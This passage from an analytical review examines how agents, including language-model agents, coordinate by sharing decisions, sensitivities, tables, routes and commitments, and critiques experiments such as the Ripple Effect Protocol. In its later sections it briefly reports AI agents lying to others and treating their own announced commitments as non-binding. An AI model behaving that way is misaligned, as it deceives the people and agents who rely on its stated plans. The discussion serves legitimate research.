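Of the five instructions Hussain and Nielbo tested that required an immediate answer, telling models to reflect raised resistance on MMLU the most, by 7.9 points, but it also lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. At those rates, the instruction improves accuracy only if an agent is right and faces a wrong group at least about twice as often as it is wrong and faces a right one. They wrote another instruction to avoid this trade-off, asking models to decide on the merits and change their answers only for a reason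 they could name. It still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

They argue that a model with no other information cannot distinguish a confident wrong group from a confident right one, so any instruction to favor or resist the group's answer affects both cases. Hao and colleagues had the same problem. They could predict fairly well which agents would adopt another's answer, but not whether the change would help. When they urged the most easily swayed agents to think independently, both harmful and helpful changes became less common, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

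Working through the problem before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in MMLU subjects where models could derive the answer, such as mathematics and physical science. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a fact or running a program would help in more cases, because the result would not depend on the model's own reasoning, but they have not tested this.

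Private facts are harder to check. An agent that hears about the dam can't confirm the report by reasoning, so it has to decide whether to believe it. Anthropic tested this with agents that chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could notice when one contradicted the others. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

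Anthropic points out that agents do badly on this test when they trust too much and on the hidden-profile test when they trust too little, so making an agent generally more sceptical would improve its results on this test but worsen them on the other. Mythos 5 did well on both, which suggests that a capable model can judge when to trust others. People also rely on reputations, courts and peer review to decide whom to believe, and agents have no equivalent yet.

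### When the facts are not what is missing

In most of these experiments, a group has to find a single right answer. When agents need to act differently from one another, agreement can do harm. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, simulated drones responding to several disasters at once. Drones whose agents discussed the situation and then chose their own destinations did better than drones bound by a group vote. The vote sent every drone to the same place, so the comparison is better evidence that acting alike can do harm than that discussion helps.

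Sharing evidence also can't help when every agent already has it. The four firms whose output swings between 60 units each and zero all know the market perfectly. Each is wrong only about what the others will do next, which it couldn't learn from sales records or customer contracts.

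## Sharing how a decision would change: theory and earlier systems

To predict what others will do next, an agent needs to know some part of their response rules. An agent's response rule *r* gives its decision *r*(*x*) in situation *x*. If a change in conditions turned *x* into *x*′, the agent's decision would change from *r*(*x*) to *r*(*x*′). The difference between the two decisions is the agent's decision flexibility with respect to that change, and a sensitivity is a message containing one such difference.

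When the firm in Chopra and colleagues' example orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, its supplier learns a second point on the firm's response rule. The firm would order 135 units if demand were 10% higher and nothing else had changed. The supplier still has to guess how the firm would respond to other changes. After a 5% rise, a firm with a smooth rule might order 7 or 8 more, but a firm that buys in crates of 15 would order 15 more or none.

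| What the agent states | Example | What the receiver can compute |
|---|---|---|
| One sensitivity | "15 more if demand rises by 10%" | The order after that exact change |
| A slope | "About 1.5 more for each 1% rise in demand" | Approximate orders after small changes in demand |
| A threshold | "I would cancel if the price rose by 8%" | Which price changes would alter the decision |
| A table for one condition | Orders at every level of demand | The order after any change in demand, if nothing else changes |
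| The full response rule | A formula or a program | The order in any situation |

The last two rows differ more than they appear to, because conditions can interact. A firm that would order 15 more if demand rose and 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved would not necessarily order 10 more if both happened. If five conditions matter and each can take ten values, a table of the full rule has 100,000 entries.

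A sensitivity can also reveal the sender's current situation, but only if it varies with that situation. The retailer that ordered 120 units would order 10 more if it expected to sell 10 more, whether a temporary spike in demand or a new customer caused the original order. The supplier would learn more from the retailer's planned order for next week.

### Restoring learning in a cascade

Agents in an information cascade choose the same option regardless of their private signals, but those signals still affect how close they are to changing their minds. Suppose earlier choices have revealed a lead of two signals for supplier A. The next retailer will choose A whatever the result of its own trial. If the trial favoured A, the lead grows to three signals, and it would take three opposing signals to make the retailer indifferent. If the trial favoured B, one opposing signal would be enough.

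We call this number the retailer's margin. Anyone who knows the public lead can subtract it from the margin to recover the trial result. With a public lead of 2, a margin of 3 gives 3 − 2 = +1, a signal for A, and a margin of 1 gives 1 − 2 = −1, a signal for B. In the table below, the first two trials favour A and the next three favour B.

| Retailer | Trial result | Public lead for A | Choice and stated margin | Choice if retailers share only decisions |
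|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | A, 1 | A |
| 2 | A | 1 | A, 2 | A |
| 3 | B | 2 | A, 1 | A |
| 4 | B | 1 | B, 0 | A |
| 5 | B | 0 | B, 1 | A |

Retailer 4's evidence is evenly balanced, so it follows its own trial. Retailer 6 then sees a lead of one for B, whereas retailers who shared only their decisions would still be choosing A. Sharing the margins has the same effect as letting everyone see all the earlier signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that beliefs then become arbitrarily close to correct as the line grows. Retailer 3 also loses nothing by stating its margin, whereas it would lose by choosing B to show what its trial found.

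Stating confidence would work just as well here. If each signal is right 70% of the time, retailer 3 is 93% sure of A after a favourable trial and 70% sure after an unfavourable one. The cascade is therefore a reason to share more than decisions, but not a reason to share flexibility rather than confidence or the trial result itself.

When agents have different stakes, they can have the same margin but different confidence. Suppose retailer 3 would pay a penalty for leaving A and would switch only if B were at least 84% likely to be reliable, which takes a lead of two signals for B. If its trial favoured B, its overall evidence favours A by one signal, so it would take three opposing signals to make it switch. A retailer with no penalty and a trial that favoured A would state the same margin. Anyone who did not know about the penalty would therefore infer the wrong trial result from retailer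 3's margin, whereas a stated confidence of 70% in A would not mislead them. But they would need the margin to predict when the retailer will switch.

Cascades return when retailers share their confidence only in rounded form. Suppose each retailer adds to its decision only whether two opposing signals would make it indifferent. The answer still reveals every trial result until one supplier is four signals ahead, when it is "no" whatever the retailer's own trial showed. This one-word addition cuts the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5% to 3.3%. If retailers instead round their confidence to the nearest 10%, learning stops at a lead of five, because 97% and 99% both become 100%. The chance of a wrong cascade is then 1.4%.

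### Three firms choose a delivery day

Computer scientists who work on distributed constraint optimisation have studied what agents need to tell one another. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016) surveys the field's methods. In the classic version of the problem, each agent controls one or more settings, each with a finite list of options, and cost functions assign a cost to each combination of linked settings. The agents all try to minimise the total cost, but each knows only the costs that involve its own settings and usually talks only to the agents it shares those costs with. The problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

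Suppose a factory, a distributor and a retailer each choose Monday or Thursday for their weekly shipments. The factory and the distributor together pay $30 a week if both choose Monday, $10 if both choose Thursday, and $60 if they choose different days. The distributor and the retailer together pay the same amounts for their choices. The retailer also pays $15 for extra staff if it chooses Thursday. All three now use Monday and pay a total of $60 a week. If all three used Thursday, they would pay $35.

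Two simple methods have agents improve their choices step by step. In the Distributed Stochastic Algorithm (DSA), each agent tells its neighbours its current choice, works out how much it could gain by changing, and decides partly at random whether to change. The randomness is useful because if two neighbours trying to agree on a day each switched to the other's day, they would still be on different days. In the Maximum Gain Message algorithm (MGM), agents send their current choices and then the most they could gain by changing. An agent changes only if its gain is the largest among its neighbours, which prevents them from overcorrecting together.

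Both methods can get stuck on Monday. The total would rise by $30 if only the factory moved to Thursday, by $60 if only the distributor did, and by $45 if only the retailer did. Under MGM, no firm has a saving to report, so none moves. Fioretto and colleagues write that DSA's randomness lets it escape such traps, but one firm would first have to accept a higher cost. Neither method guarantees a good result.

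Moving in pairs doesn't help either. The cheapest such move, by the factory and the distributor, raises the total to $70. Only a joint move by all three firms lowers the total. *DCOP Games for Multi-agent Coordination* (Pearce, Maheswaran and Tambe, 2004) classifies resting points like this one by the degree of coordination among the agents.

### Sending a table instead of a choice

Petcu and Faltings introduced DPOP, a method that always finds the best combination, in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*. The agents first form a tree, here with the factory at the top, the distributor below it and the retailer at the bottom. Starting at the bottom, each agent sends the one above it a table of the lowest cost its part of the tree can achieve for each choice the agent above might make.

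| Message | If the receiver chooses Monday | If the receiver chooses Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer to distributor | $30, with the retailer on Monday | $25, with the retailer on Thursday |
| Distributor to factory | $60, with both on Monday | $35, with both on Thursday |

To fill in the last entry, the distributor supposes that the factory chooses Thursday. If the distributor then chose Monday, the cost would be $60 for the mismatch with the factory plus $30 from the retailer's table, or $90. If it chose Thursday, the cost would be $10 plus $25, or $35, so it enters that lower total. The factory receives both entries, $60 and $35, and chooses Thursday. It tells the distributor its choice, and the distributor looks up its own best reply and tells the retailer. The firms need four messages, and none of them has to try a bad combination.

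These tables show what each choice costs as well as decision flexibility. Suppose the retailer only tells the distributor, "I will choose whatever day you choose." That is its complete response rule whether Thursday staff cost $15 or $45. But the three firms should move to Thursday if the staff cost $15 and stay on Monday if they cost $45, because Thursday would then cost the firms $65. An agent that knows exactly how others will respond can still make a poor joint choice if it doesn't know what those responses cost them.

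DPOP's weakness is the size of its tables. If the retailer also shared costs with the factory, its table would need an entry for every combination of the factory's and the distributor's choices. With *d* options per agent, the largest table has up to *d*^*w* entries, where *w*, the induced width, measures how densely the agents' links overlap. The induced width is 1 for a tree and 2 for a ring of any length, so DPOP can handle very large groups if their links are sparse.

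| Method | What agents send | Size of the largest message | Finds the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Current choice | One value | No guarantee |
| MGM | Current choice, then largest possible saving | One value | No guarantee |
| Max-Sum | Running cost estimate for each option | *d* values | Guaranteed if the links form no loops |
| DPOP | Lowest achievable cost for each combination of linked choices | Up to *d*^*w* values | Always |

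Petcu and Faltings report both sides of this trade-off. In four small sensor-placement problems, DPOP needed 18 to 30 messages, while four versions of an earlier exact method needed between 82 and 1,898. In a meeting-scheduling test with eight time slots, increasing the number of agents from 30 to 100 raised the number of messages only from 95 to 373, but the largest table grew from 512 entries to about 262,000. They note that many of the largest tables would probably stay inside a single agent scheduling several meetings.

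They also suggest limiting message size by having the receiver ask for the entries one option at a time, or by having agents send upper and lower bounds on cost instead of exact values, though using bounds gives up the guarantee. *GDBA Revisited* (2025) still describes exact methods as unsuitable for large-scale applications because the coordination they require grows exponentially with problem size.

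Language-model agents may have trouble following such methods. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents problems such as choosing a colour that differs from every neighbour's. Some agents had to invent their own strategy, while others received all or part of a classical algorithm in pseudocode, a simplified form of program code. Partial pseudocode consistently beat no guidance. Guidance based on simple local rules was more reliable than guidance based on a backtracking search of all the possibilities, although only the search guarantees the best answer. The study did not test DPOP, but the result suggests that a method's guarantee may be of little use to agents that can't carry out its steps exactly.

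### Prices and gradients

Agents can often replace a large table with a few numbers if their costs change smoothly. Suppose two workshops share 12 hours of machine time. When a workshop has *h* hours, a little more time is worth 20 − *h* dollars an hour to the first workshop and 14 − *h* to the second. If they split the time equally, these values are $14 and $8, so they gain by moving time to the first workshop. They stop when the first has 9 hours and the second has 3, because extra time is then worth $11 an hour to both.

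Each of these values is a slope, the change in profit for a small change in hours. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each setting an agent could adjust. A coordinator could reach the same result by announcing a price for machine time and raising it until the workshops together asked for no more than 12 hours. At $11 an hour, they would ask for 9 and 3. The coordinator would not need to know anything about the workshops' customers, staff or products.

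Chopra and colleagues present methods in which agents exchange dual variables (the mathematical name for such prices) or gradients as forerunners of their protocol. They argue that these methods assume numerical signals and a shared objective, while language-model agents reason in words and often have partly conflicting goals.

A slope describes only what happens near the current choice. With 9 and 3 hours, the workshops earn $177 together. Suppose the second workshop could instead earn $200 from a job that needs all 12 hours. The value it places on a few more minutes would not reveal this. Like the three firms on Monday, the workshops would be stuck because no small change leads to the better arrangement. A single sensitivity has the same limitation, unless it happens to describe the right large change.

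### Routers that announce only their choice

Internet routing is a much older and larger example of agents that share little more than their decisions. The internet's separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which destinations they can reach. A router may have several routes to a destination, but it normally passes on only the one it has chosen. McPherson, Gill and colleagues (2002) showed in *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* that this can make routers inside a single network change their routes endlessly.

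If every router in a network sent every other router the routes it had learned from outside, they would all have the same information. That takes too many connections in a large network, so operators often group routers into clusters. In each cluster, a router called a route reflector collects the routes and passes on its best one.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, reflectors East and West belong to the same network, which can reach a destination through two neighbouring networks, Alpha and Beta. East's cluster has one exit to Alpha and one to Beta (Beta-1). West's cluster has another exit to Beta (Beta-2). Beta has marked Beta-2 as the preferred exit. The routers apply such preferences only when they compare routes through the same neighbour, and then choose the nearest of the remaining exits.

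| Step | Reflector | Routes it can see, with distances | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | Alpha (5), Beta-1 (4) | Beta-1 | It is nearer. |
| 2 | West | Beta-1 (5), Beta-2 (12) | Beta-2 | Beta prefers it. |
| 3 | East | Alpha (5), Beta-1 (4), Beta-2 (13) | Alpha | Beta-2 rules out Beta-1, and Alpha is nearer than Beta-2. |
| 4 | West | Alpha (6), Beta-2 (12) | Alpha | It is nearer. |

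Because West has chosen Alpha, it stops announcing Beta-2. East again has only Alpha and Beta-1 to choose from, so it returns to Beta-1 and the cycle repeats. Each router follows its rule correctly at every step. If both routers had all three routes available, Beta-2 would rule out Beta-1, and both would choose Alpha and keep it.

McPherson and colleagues listed several workarounds, such as setting the distances between clusters higher than those within them. But they considered it unreasonable to rely on such design rules in the long term and called for changes to the protocol.

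*Solutions for BGP Persistent Route Oscillation* (Walton, Retana and colleagues, 2016) specifies two changes to what reflectors announce. In the first, reflectors announce every available route, which gives routers the same information as if they were all connected to one another. In the second, reflectors announce only the best route through each neighbouring network. This takes fewer messages but works only if distances within clusters are much smaller than those between them. Either change stops oscillations that involve neighbours' requests about which exit to use. According to the paper, such requests play a part in virtually all known cases of persistent oscillation within a network.

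The extra routes use memory and can affect how quickly a network settles after a change. Walton and colleagues therefore recommend first considering whether a simple change of settings would solve the problem, and announcing extra routes only for the affected destinations.

This repair is a good precedent for sharing more than decisions, but a weaker one for sharing flexibility. East and West already follow the same rule for choosing among routes but lack information about each other's options, so the additional routes are closer to evidence than to a statement of how either router would respond.

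### Conflicts that more routes cannot cure

Additional routes do not help when separate networks have preferences that no set of routes can satisfy. Suppose networks 1, 2 and 3 form a ring around a destination, each with a direct link to it. Network 1 prefers to send its traffic through 2, network 2 through 3, and network 3 through 1, but each will go through its neighbour only if that neighbour uses its own direct link.

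If network 1 goes direct, network 3 goes through it. Network 2 can no longer go through 3, so it goes direct. Network 1 then switches to the route through 2, which forces 3 back to its direct link, and 2 switches to the route through 3. That forces 1 back to its direct link, and the cycle repeats. In a stable arrangement, each network would go direct exactly when the next one did not, which is impossible with three networks in a ring.

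Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, analysed such conflicts in general. They define a dispute wheel as a circle of networks that each prefer a route through the next one. If a set of preferences contains no dispute wheel, exactly one stable arrangement exists, and the routers always reach it, even after links fail. The routers may still settle when there is a dispute wheel, but this is not guaranteed. Griffin and colleagues added that nobody knew at the time whether such conflicts had caused any of the instability engineers had observed on the internet.

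Agents' current choices can hide a conflict. In one of their examples, four networks have a stable set of routes, but if a single link fails, no stable set remains. An observer could in principle discover this problem beforehand from the networks' full response rules, but not from the routes in use alone.

This is difficult in practice. Griffin and colleagues report that networks did not widely share their routing policies, or published only incomplete versions. Even with complete knowledge of the policies, deciding whether a set of preferences has a stable solution is NP-complete, as hard as many famously difficult problems in scheduling and logic. If no stable solution exists, a network still has to change its preferences.

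One alternative is to restrict the rules that networks may use, so that networks don't need to know one another's rules. If every network prefers the route that crosses the fewest other networks, for example, no dispute wheel can form. But networks often have commercial reasons to prefer a longer route, and BGP lets them.

Griffin and Wilfong proposed another repair in *A Safe Path Vector Protocol* (2000), which adds to each message a history of the changes that led a router to its current route. For example, network 3 would report that it went back to its direct link because network 1 had switched to a route through 2. When a conflict keeps routers changing their choices, the histories form circles that show which networks are involved. Routers can then discard the routes whose histories contain a circle, and Griffin and colleagues report that this guarantees that the routers settle. The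 three networks would not have to publish their full preferences, but at least one of them would have to give up a route it prefers.

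## The Ripple Effect Protocol and its experiments

The classical methods exchange tables, prices or routes in fixed formats. The Ripple Effect Protocol (REP), which Chopra and colleagues introduced in October 2025, lets language-model agents send their neighbours sensitivities along with each decision, either as numbers or in ordinary language. The protocol then uses the sensitivities to adjust a few settings, called coordination variables, that guide each agent's next decision. In a supply chain, one such variable is the amount of stock a firm aims to hold.

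### One round of the protocol

A network determines which agents are neighbours. In a supply chain, the wholesaler's neighbours are the retailer and the distributor. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent receives its neighbours' latest decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivities, using its coordination variables and its private constraints.
3. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities and updates the agent's coordination variables.
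4. If the whole group has to agree on something, such as a price, the protocol takes the median of all the agents' values and gives it to everyone.

If *θ*(*i*, *t*) stands for agent *i*'s coordination variables in round *t*, the update in step 3 is

*θ*(*i*, *t* + 1) = *θ*(*i*, *t*) + Agg(sensitivities from *i*'s neighbours in round *t*).

"Agg" is whatever rule combines the messages. For numbers, it can be a weighted average. For text, a language model reads the messages and proposes changes to the variables. News from the retailer reaches the factory through the wholesaler and then the distributor, each of which sends new sensitivities after its own variables change.

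The median in step 4 limits the influence of extreme values. If five friends' preferred ticket prices are $8, $10, $12, $13 and $60, the median is $12, while the average is $20.60.

The paper also contains a second version of the formula, which subtracts the combined signal instead of adding it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's satisfaction changes by −0.8 for each unit increase in price. If the price is $12 and the step size is 1, adding the signal lowers the price to $11.20, as the agent would like, but subtracting it raises the price to $12.80. A program could correct this by reversing the sign when it combines the messages, but Chopra and colleagues do not specify this step. In their sample code, the protocol combines the neighbours' messages before the agent decides, so the messages affect the current decision and not just the next one.

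The price example also uses "sensitivity" loosely, to mean how much an agent likes an outcome rather than how its decision would change. Both kinds of information can be useful, as the example of the three firms choosing a delivery day showed, but a test that uses one kind is weak evidence about the other.

### Following one message

In the paper's example, a firm orders 120 units and adds two sensitivities and a remark that the current spike seems temporary. Its message feeds into two coordination variables, a target inventory and an "order adjustment factor". Chopra and colleagues give no values for these, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

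Suppose the firm is a retailer that normally orders 100 units, and its wholesaler aims to hold 200. The adjustment factor is the fraction of a shortage that the wholesaler makes up at once, and it starts at 1. The wholesaler receives its usual 100 units, ships 120, and has 180 left. If it treats 120 as the new level of demand, it orders 120 plus the missing 20, or 140.

Under REP, a language model reads the retailer's message before the wholesaler places its next order. The model might leave the target at 200 and cut the adjustment factor to 0.5. If the wholesaler also expects demand to return to 100, it orders 100 plus half of the shortfall of 20, or 110. It sends this order to the distributor along with its own sensitivities.

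Here the remark that the spike seems temporary does more of the work than either sensitivity.

### The Beer Game

Chopra and colleagues tested REP on a supply chain, a fishery and a group scheduling problem. All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Agents in the comparison group sent one another their decisions and reasons in free text. The researchers ran each configuration three to five times.

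In the Beer Game, customer demand doubled in round 4 of 20. The comparison chain cost $7,300 in total and took more than 10 rounds to settle. With sensitivities expressed in words, the chain cost $4,251, or 41.8% less, and settled within three or four rounds. With numerical sensitivities, it cost $4,680.

Numbers alone therefore produced 86% of the saving. Chopra and colleagues attribute the rest to text's ability to convey more, such as whether a change is a brief fluctuation or a lasting shift. If they are right, such judgements matter less to REP's success than the example of the 120 units suggests.

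REP still fell well short of the best possible result. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), a follow-up article by the paper's lead author, puts the cost under a central controller with full information at $2,619. If that figure applies to the same version of the game, REP closed about 65% of the gap between the comparison chain's cost and the best possible cost. Newer models have run the game at much lower cost in other experiments, but differences in set-up make the costs hard to compare.

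With so few runs, chance could account for some of the difference. Long and colleagues point out that language-model agents can decide differently from run to run even when customer demand is the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of the total cost was 40% of the mean, with five runs in each group. The $3,049 saving would then be about twice its standard error, which is borderline evidence of a real effect. The $429 advantage of words over numbers would be less than half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Costs may have varied less than this with Claude 3 Haiku, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's outputs less random.

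### The fishing game

The second test was Fishbanks, a simulation in which companies with conflicting interests decide how many boats to send to shared fishing grounds. The coordination variables were sustainable quotas. In one sample message, a company reports signs that the fish are recovering and says a conservative approach makes sense "if others also coordinate".

REP delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The companies kept the fishery above the researchers' viability threshold two seasons longer than the comparison group did. Averaged over five runs, their sustainability score was 25.2% higher, the health of the fish population 28.9% higher and a measure of coordination 16.1% higher. They also avoided the comparison group's 2.5% financial loss. All three improvements are smaller than the 41–100% range given in the paper's abstract for the three tests.

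The description of the experiment is inconsistent. The set-up specifies five to eight agents and 20 rounds, but the results come from 12 agents and eight seasons.

The companies' messages mix evidence about the fish with conditional offers to hold back. The offers may have mattered more, since evidence alone should not resolve a conflict of interest. But the offers were not binding, and the protocol also gave every company a quota to aim for, which could have encouraged restraint even if no company had learned anything about the others' flexibility.

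### Choosing a time and a price

In the third test, 20 agents with different budgets and schedules had to agree on when to see a film and what to pay. Each agent said whether it would take part and how changes in time or price would affect that decision. The protocol adjusted the proposal, the agents voted again, and the median became the new shared proposal.

Agreement reached 70–75% under REP. Getting to the 70% threshold took four rounds when every agent could talk to every other, six when the network was 30% sparse and nine when it was 60% sparse. The comparison group never got above 35% agreement, even when fully connected.

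This is the largest difference of the three and probably the least informative. According to the paper's set-up, both groups used the same consensus rules, but in its description of this test, the comparison group had "no mechanism to align the full network". If so, the protocol kept giving one group a common proposal, while the other had to find one through separate conversations. A fairer test would have taken the median of the comparison group's preferred times and prices as well.

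Chopra and colleagues also report how the method scales from 5 to 200 agents. They write that the graph "projects" the number of rounds needed, so some of the points may be extrapolations. The text gives a range of 3 to 9 rounds, but the caption gives 3 to 15. They also report that the comparison group converged in 7 to 10 rounds with up to 20 agents, which is hard to reconcile with its failure in the 20-agent test. The timing results are more straightforward. With 200 agents, sharing sensitivities took 3% of the running time, the language model took 38%, and waiting took 59%.

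### Which part of the protocol helped?

The comparison agents in Chopra and colleagues' experiments shared their reasons as well as their decisions. The experiments therefore cannot show how much harm comes from sharing only decisions, although the paper's conclusion says that REP outperformed "decision-only communication". They are relevant to the stronger claim that agents who already share their reasons also need to share their flexibility.

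The comparison changes too many things at once to establish even that claim. REP agents send sensitivities and also have coordination variables, and in the text version a language model interprets the messages for them. Any of these could have lowered costs. A target inventory might steady a supply chain by itself, much as announcing a good ordering rule steadied human players. An adjustment factor below 1 would dampen swings whatever the messages contained, just as the four firms' output settled when each firm moved only part of the way to its preferred level.

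The numerical result does not show whether the sensitivities themselves helped, since the numerical version also had coordination variables. Three more comparison groups could show this. One would have coordination variables that the protocol updates from decisions and reasons alone. Another would receive the sensitivities as ordinary messages, without the variables. A third would run the full protocol with sensitivities copied from unrelated games. If costs fell just as much in the third group, the agents could not have been benefiting from the information in the sensitivities.

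The benefit of sharing sensitivities also depends on the model. An agent based on a stronger model might benefit less, because it could infer much of the same information from a neighbour's past orders and stated reasons, or more, because it could make better use of the sensitivities. Chopra and colleagues assume throughout that agents are cooperative and report their sensitivities honestly.

### The follow-up and the code

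Chopra later reported a new fishing game in which six identical agents each tried to maximise their own catch over 35 rounds. As before, the comparison agents shared their decisions and reasons. Both groups overfished at first, cutting the fish population from about 2,500 to below 200.

| Result after 35 rounds | Decisions and reasons | REP |
|---|---|---|
| Fish remaining | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
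| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

In the comparison group, most agents eventually cut back, but at different times, so one company's increase in fishing could undo the others' cuts. REP agents cut back at roughly the same time, and the fish recovered. The agents later overfished again, and the fish recovered again. Because the population rose and fell in cycles, the number of fish left in round 35 depends partly on when the game stopped. The total catch, which was 30% higher under REP, is a better measure of success over the whole game.

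This result is better than the one in the original test, where the stock only declined more slowly. But Chopra does not name the model or give the number of runs, and the comparison again introduces sensitivities and coordination variables together. The article also reports that REP beat teams of MBA students at the Beer Game, but does not give the teams' costs.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the experiments. AgentTorch, the open-source project that hosts the protocol, lists a public repository for it, but the listing shows no programming language. GitHub normally displays one when a repository contains code, so it is unclear whether outsiders could use the repository to rerun the experiments.

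### Announcing plans before acting

Other researchers have since built systems in which agents share their intentions. An intention is less informative than a sensitivity because it covers only the conditions the agent expects. But it is easier to state, and others can check it against what the agent then does.

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that work for different people. Before acting, an agent announces its goal and the files or other resources it will use. A coordinator looks for overlaps and asks the agents involved how to resolve them. In one demonstration, an agent planned to fix a security flaw while another planned to tidy up some of the same code. The coordinator asked them separately, and both said the security fix should go first. The second agent therefore had to reveal its flexibility only where the plans clashed.

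In a test with three agents reviewing a software change, the protocol cut the total time from 132 seconds to 27. Without the protocol, the agents worked one after another with a human mediating, so much of the gain came from letting them work in parallel. Qian and colleagues ran the test once and measured speed, not the quality of the reviews.

Stronger evidence comes from the coding experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, in which some pairs of agents had to announce each intended change and reconcile it with their partner before continuing. Besides Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers tested three models with freely downloadable weights, each in two coding programs. When the two agents' requests clashed, these agents succeeded 19% of the time if they only knew about each other, 24% if they could message freely, and 27% if they had to announce changes. A single agent given both requests succeeded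 60% of the time.

Announcements did little good partly because the agents often didn't notice them. The Claude agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. REP avoids this problem by working in fixed rounds, so every message arrives before the next decision, but real agents often work at different speeds.

In some pairs, each agent left the merging to the other. Pairs did better when they decided who would edit the disputed code. Among Claude agents that knew each other's requests, pairs that did so succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 29% for pairs that did not. This agreement may not explain the whole difference, because it may have been easier to reach on easier tasks.

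### Declaring changes that may not be needed

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) comes closer to sharing flexibility. Before writing code, each agent lists the changes it will make and others it might need. A conventional program, not a language model, then decides which agents may work at the same time. Listing a possible change does not reserve anything. When an agent tries to make one, the program checks it against all agents' current claims and allows or blocks it.

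Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, with one run of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Pairs made to work in turn | Pairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work with no declarations | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| All declared changes reserved from the start | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Possible changes reserved only when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Always working in turn | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

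The more flexible arrangement let half of the pairs work in parallel, but only three succeeded. In two runs, the program stopped an agent that tried to make an undeclared change, which suggests that agents cannot always foresee what they will need to do. There are too few results to rank the arrangements. Every pair worked in turn in both the second and fourth arrangements, yet six pairs succeeded in one and four in the other. Nikolaev presents the test only as a check that the mechanism works.

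Agents can also respond to a specific proposal instead of describing in advance how they would respond to many possible ones. In *Proxifield* (2026), an agent sends a provisional action and the reasons for it to selected other agents. Each recipient accepts it, rejects it, or suggests an alternative with an explanation.

### Commitments that others can rely on

A stated response is of little use if the agent later does something else. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Lie*, 2026) found that some models treat announced actions as binding while others treat them as talk without consequences, so identically worded messages from different models can deserve different amounts of trust.

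One remedy is to have software enforce the response. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a board game for two agents. Each agent has to cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for every step. Both start with two green chips for the start and goal squares. The rest of one agent's chips are red and the rest of the other's are blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

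In one version, agents promise to pay for a number of each other's steps but can break the promise later, so an agent that helps first risks getting nothing back. With a contract, the agents negotiate beforehand which squares each will pay for, and a language model turns their agreement into a list that software can apply. When an agent steps on a listed square, the software takes the chip from its partner. A partner that has run out of chips scores zero for the game.

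Such a contract is a small part of a response rule, with a condition ("if you step here") and a response ("I pay one red chip"). Software carries it out, so the other agent can plan around it without trusting anyone. Wyse and colleagues also tested contracts in ordinary language, which a language model interprets at each move, and contracts that transfer points at the end. They found across six models that contracts can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves. They considered contracts especially relevant when one agent can reach the goal alone, because that agent has little reason to help the other.

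*GenCoord* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents in a simulated physical world. The agents send each other sequences of physical skills that the receiver's software can carry out directly, and the system checks their commitments in the environment.

### Showing the whole strategy

Agents can go further and reveal their full response rules. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a tournament in which each player's strategy is a short plain-language document that everyone can read. One player either splits a pot equally with another or keeps it all, and this choice can depend on the other player's document. A language model reads both documents and applies the deciding player's strategy.

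Each of nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles. The players value additional money less the more they have, so with a pot of 60, the receiver gains about five times as much value from getting half as the giver loses by sharing. The best strategy was "Mirror", which shares only with players that would share with it. By Glass's scoring formula, it earned about 59 points, compared with 48 for a player that always shared and 40 for one that always kept everything. Seven of the other eight strategies refused to share with this selfish player.

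Conditional strategies can also be circular. If two players both follow "I share if you would share with me", both sharing and both refusing are consistent with the rule. The language model chose sharing when Mirror met itself, but the rule doesn't require that. The fishing companies' offers to hold back "if others do the same" have the same problem. Even if every company is sincere, the offers are consistent with all of them holding back or none of them doing so. A company would have to commit to going first, or the group would need a rule for choosing between the two outcomes.

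Glass notes another drawback of plain language, which is that the model interpreting a document can misread a cooperative strategy and refuse to share with it. Computer code is more exact. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that read their opponents' programs before choosing a move, and the models developed ways to analyse the other program's code and adapt to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that experiments with such games have found deceptive as well as cooperative behaviour, so an agent may still misread a rule it can inspect, and the rule's author may not have meant well.

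## When shared flexibility is inaccurate, dishonest or harmful

A supplier that reads "15 more if demand rises by 10%" has to assume that the retailer knows how it would respond and is telling the truth. Even an accurate, honest message of this kind could help rival firms keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### Do models know what would change their decisions?

Anyone who can rerun an agent can check the sensitivities it reports. If an agent says it would order 15 more units after a 10% rise in demand, an experimenter can rerun it with demand 10% higher and everything else unchanged, and see whether it orders 15 more. The tests below did this with models that classified cases, answered questions or wrote code, not with ordering agents.

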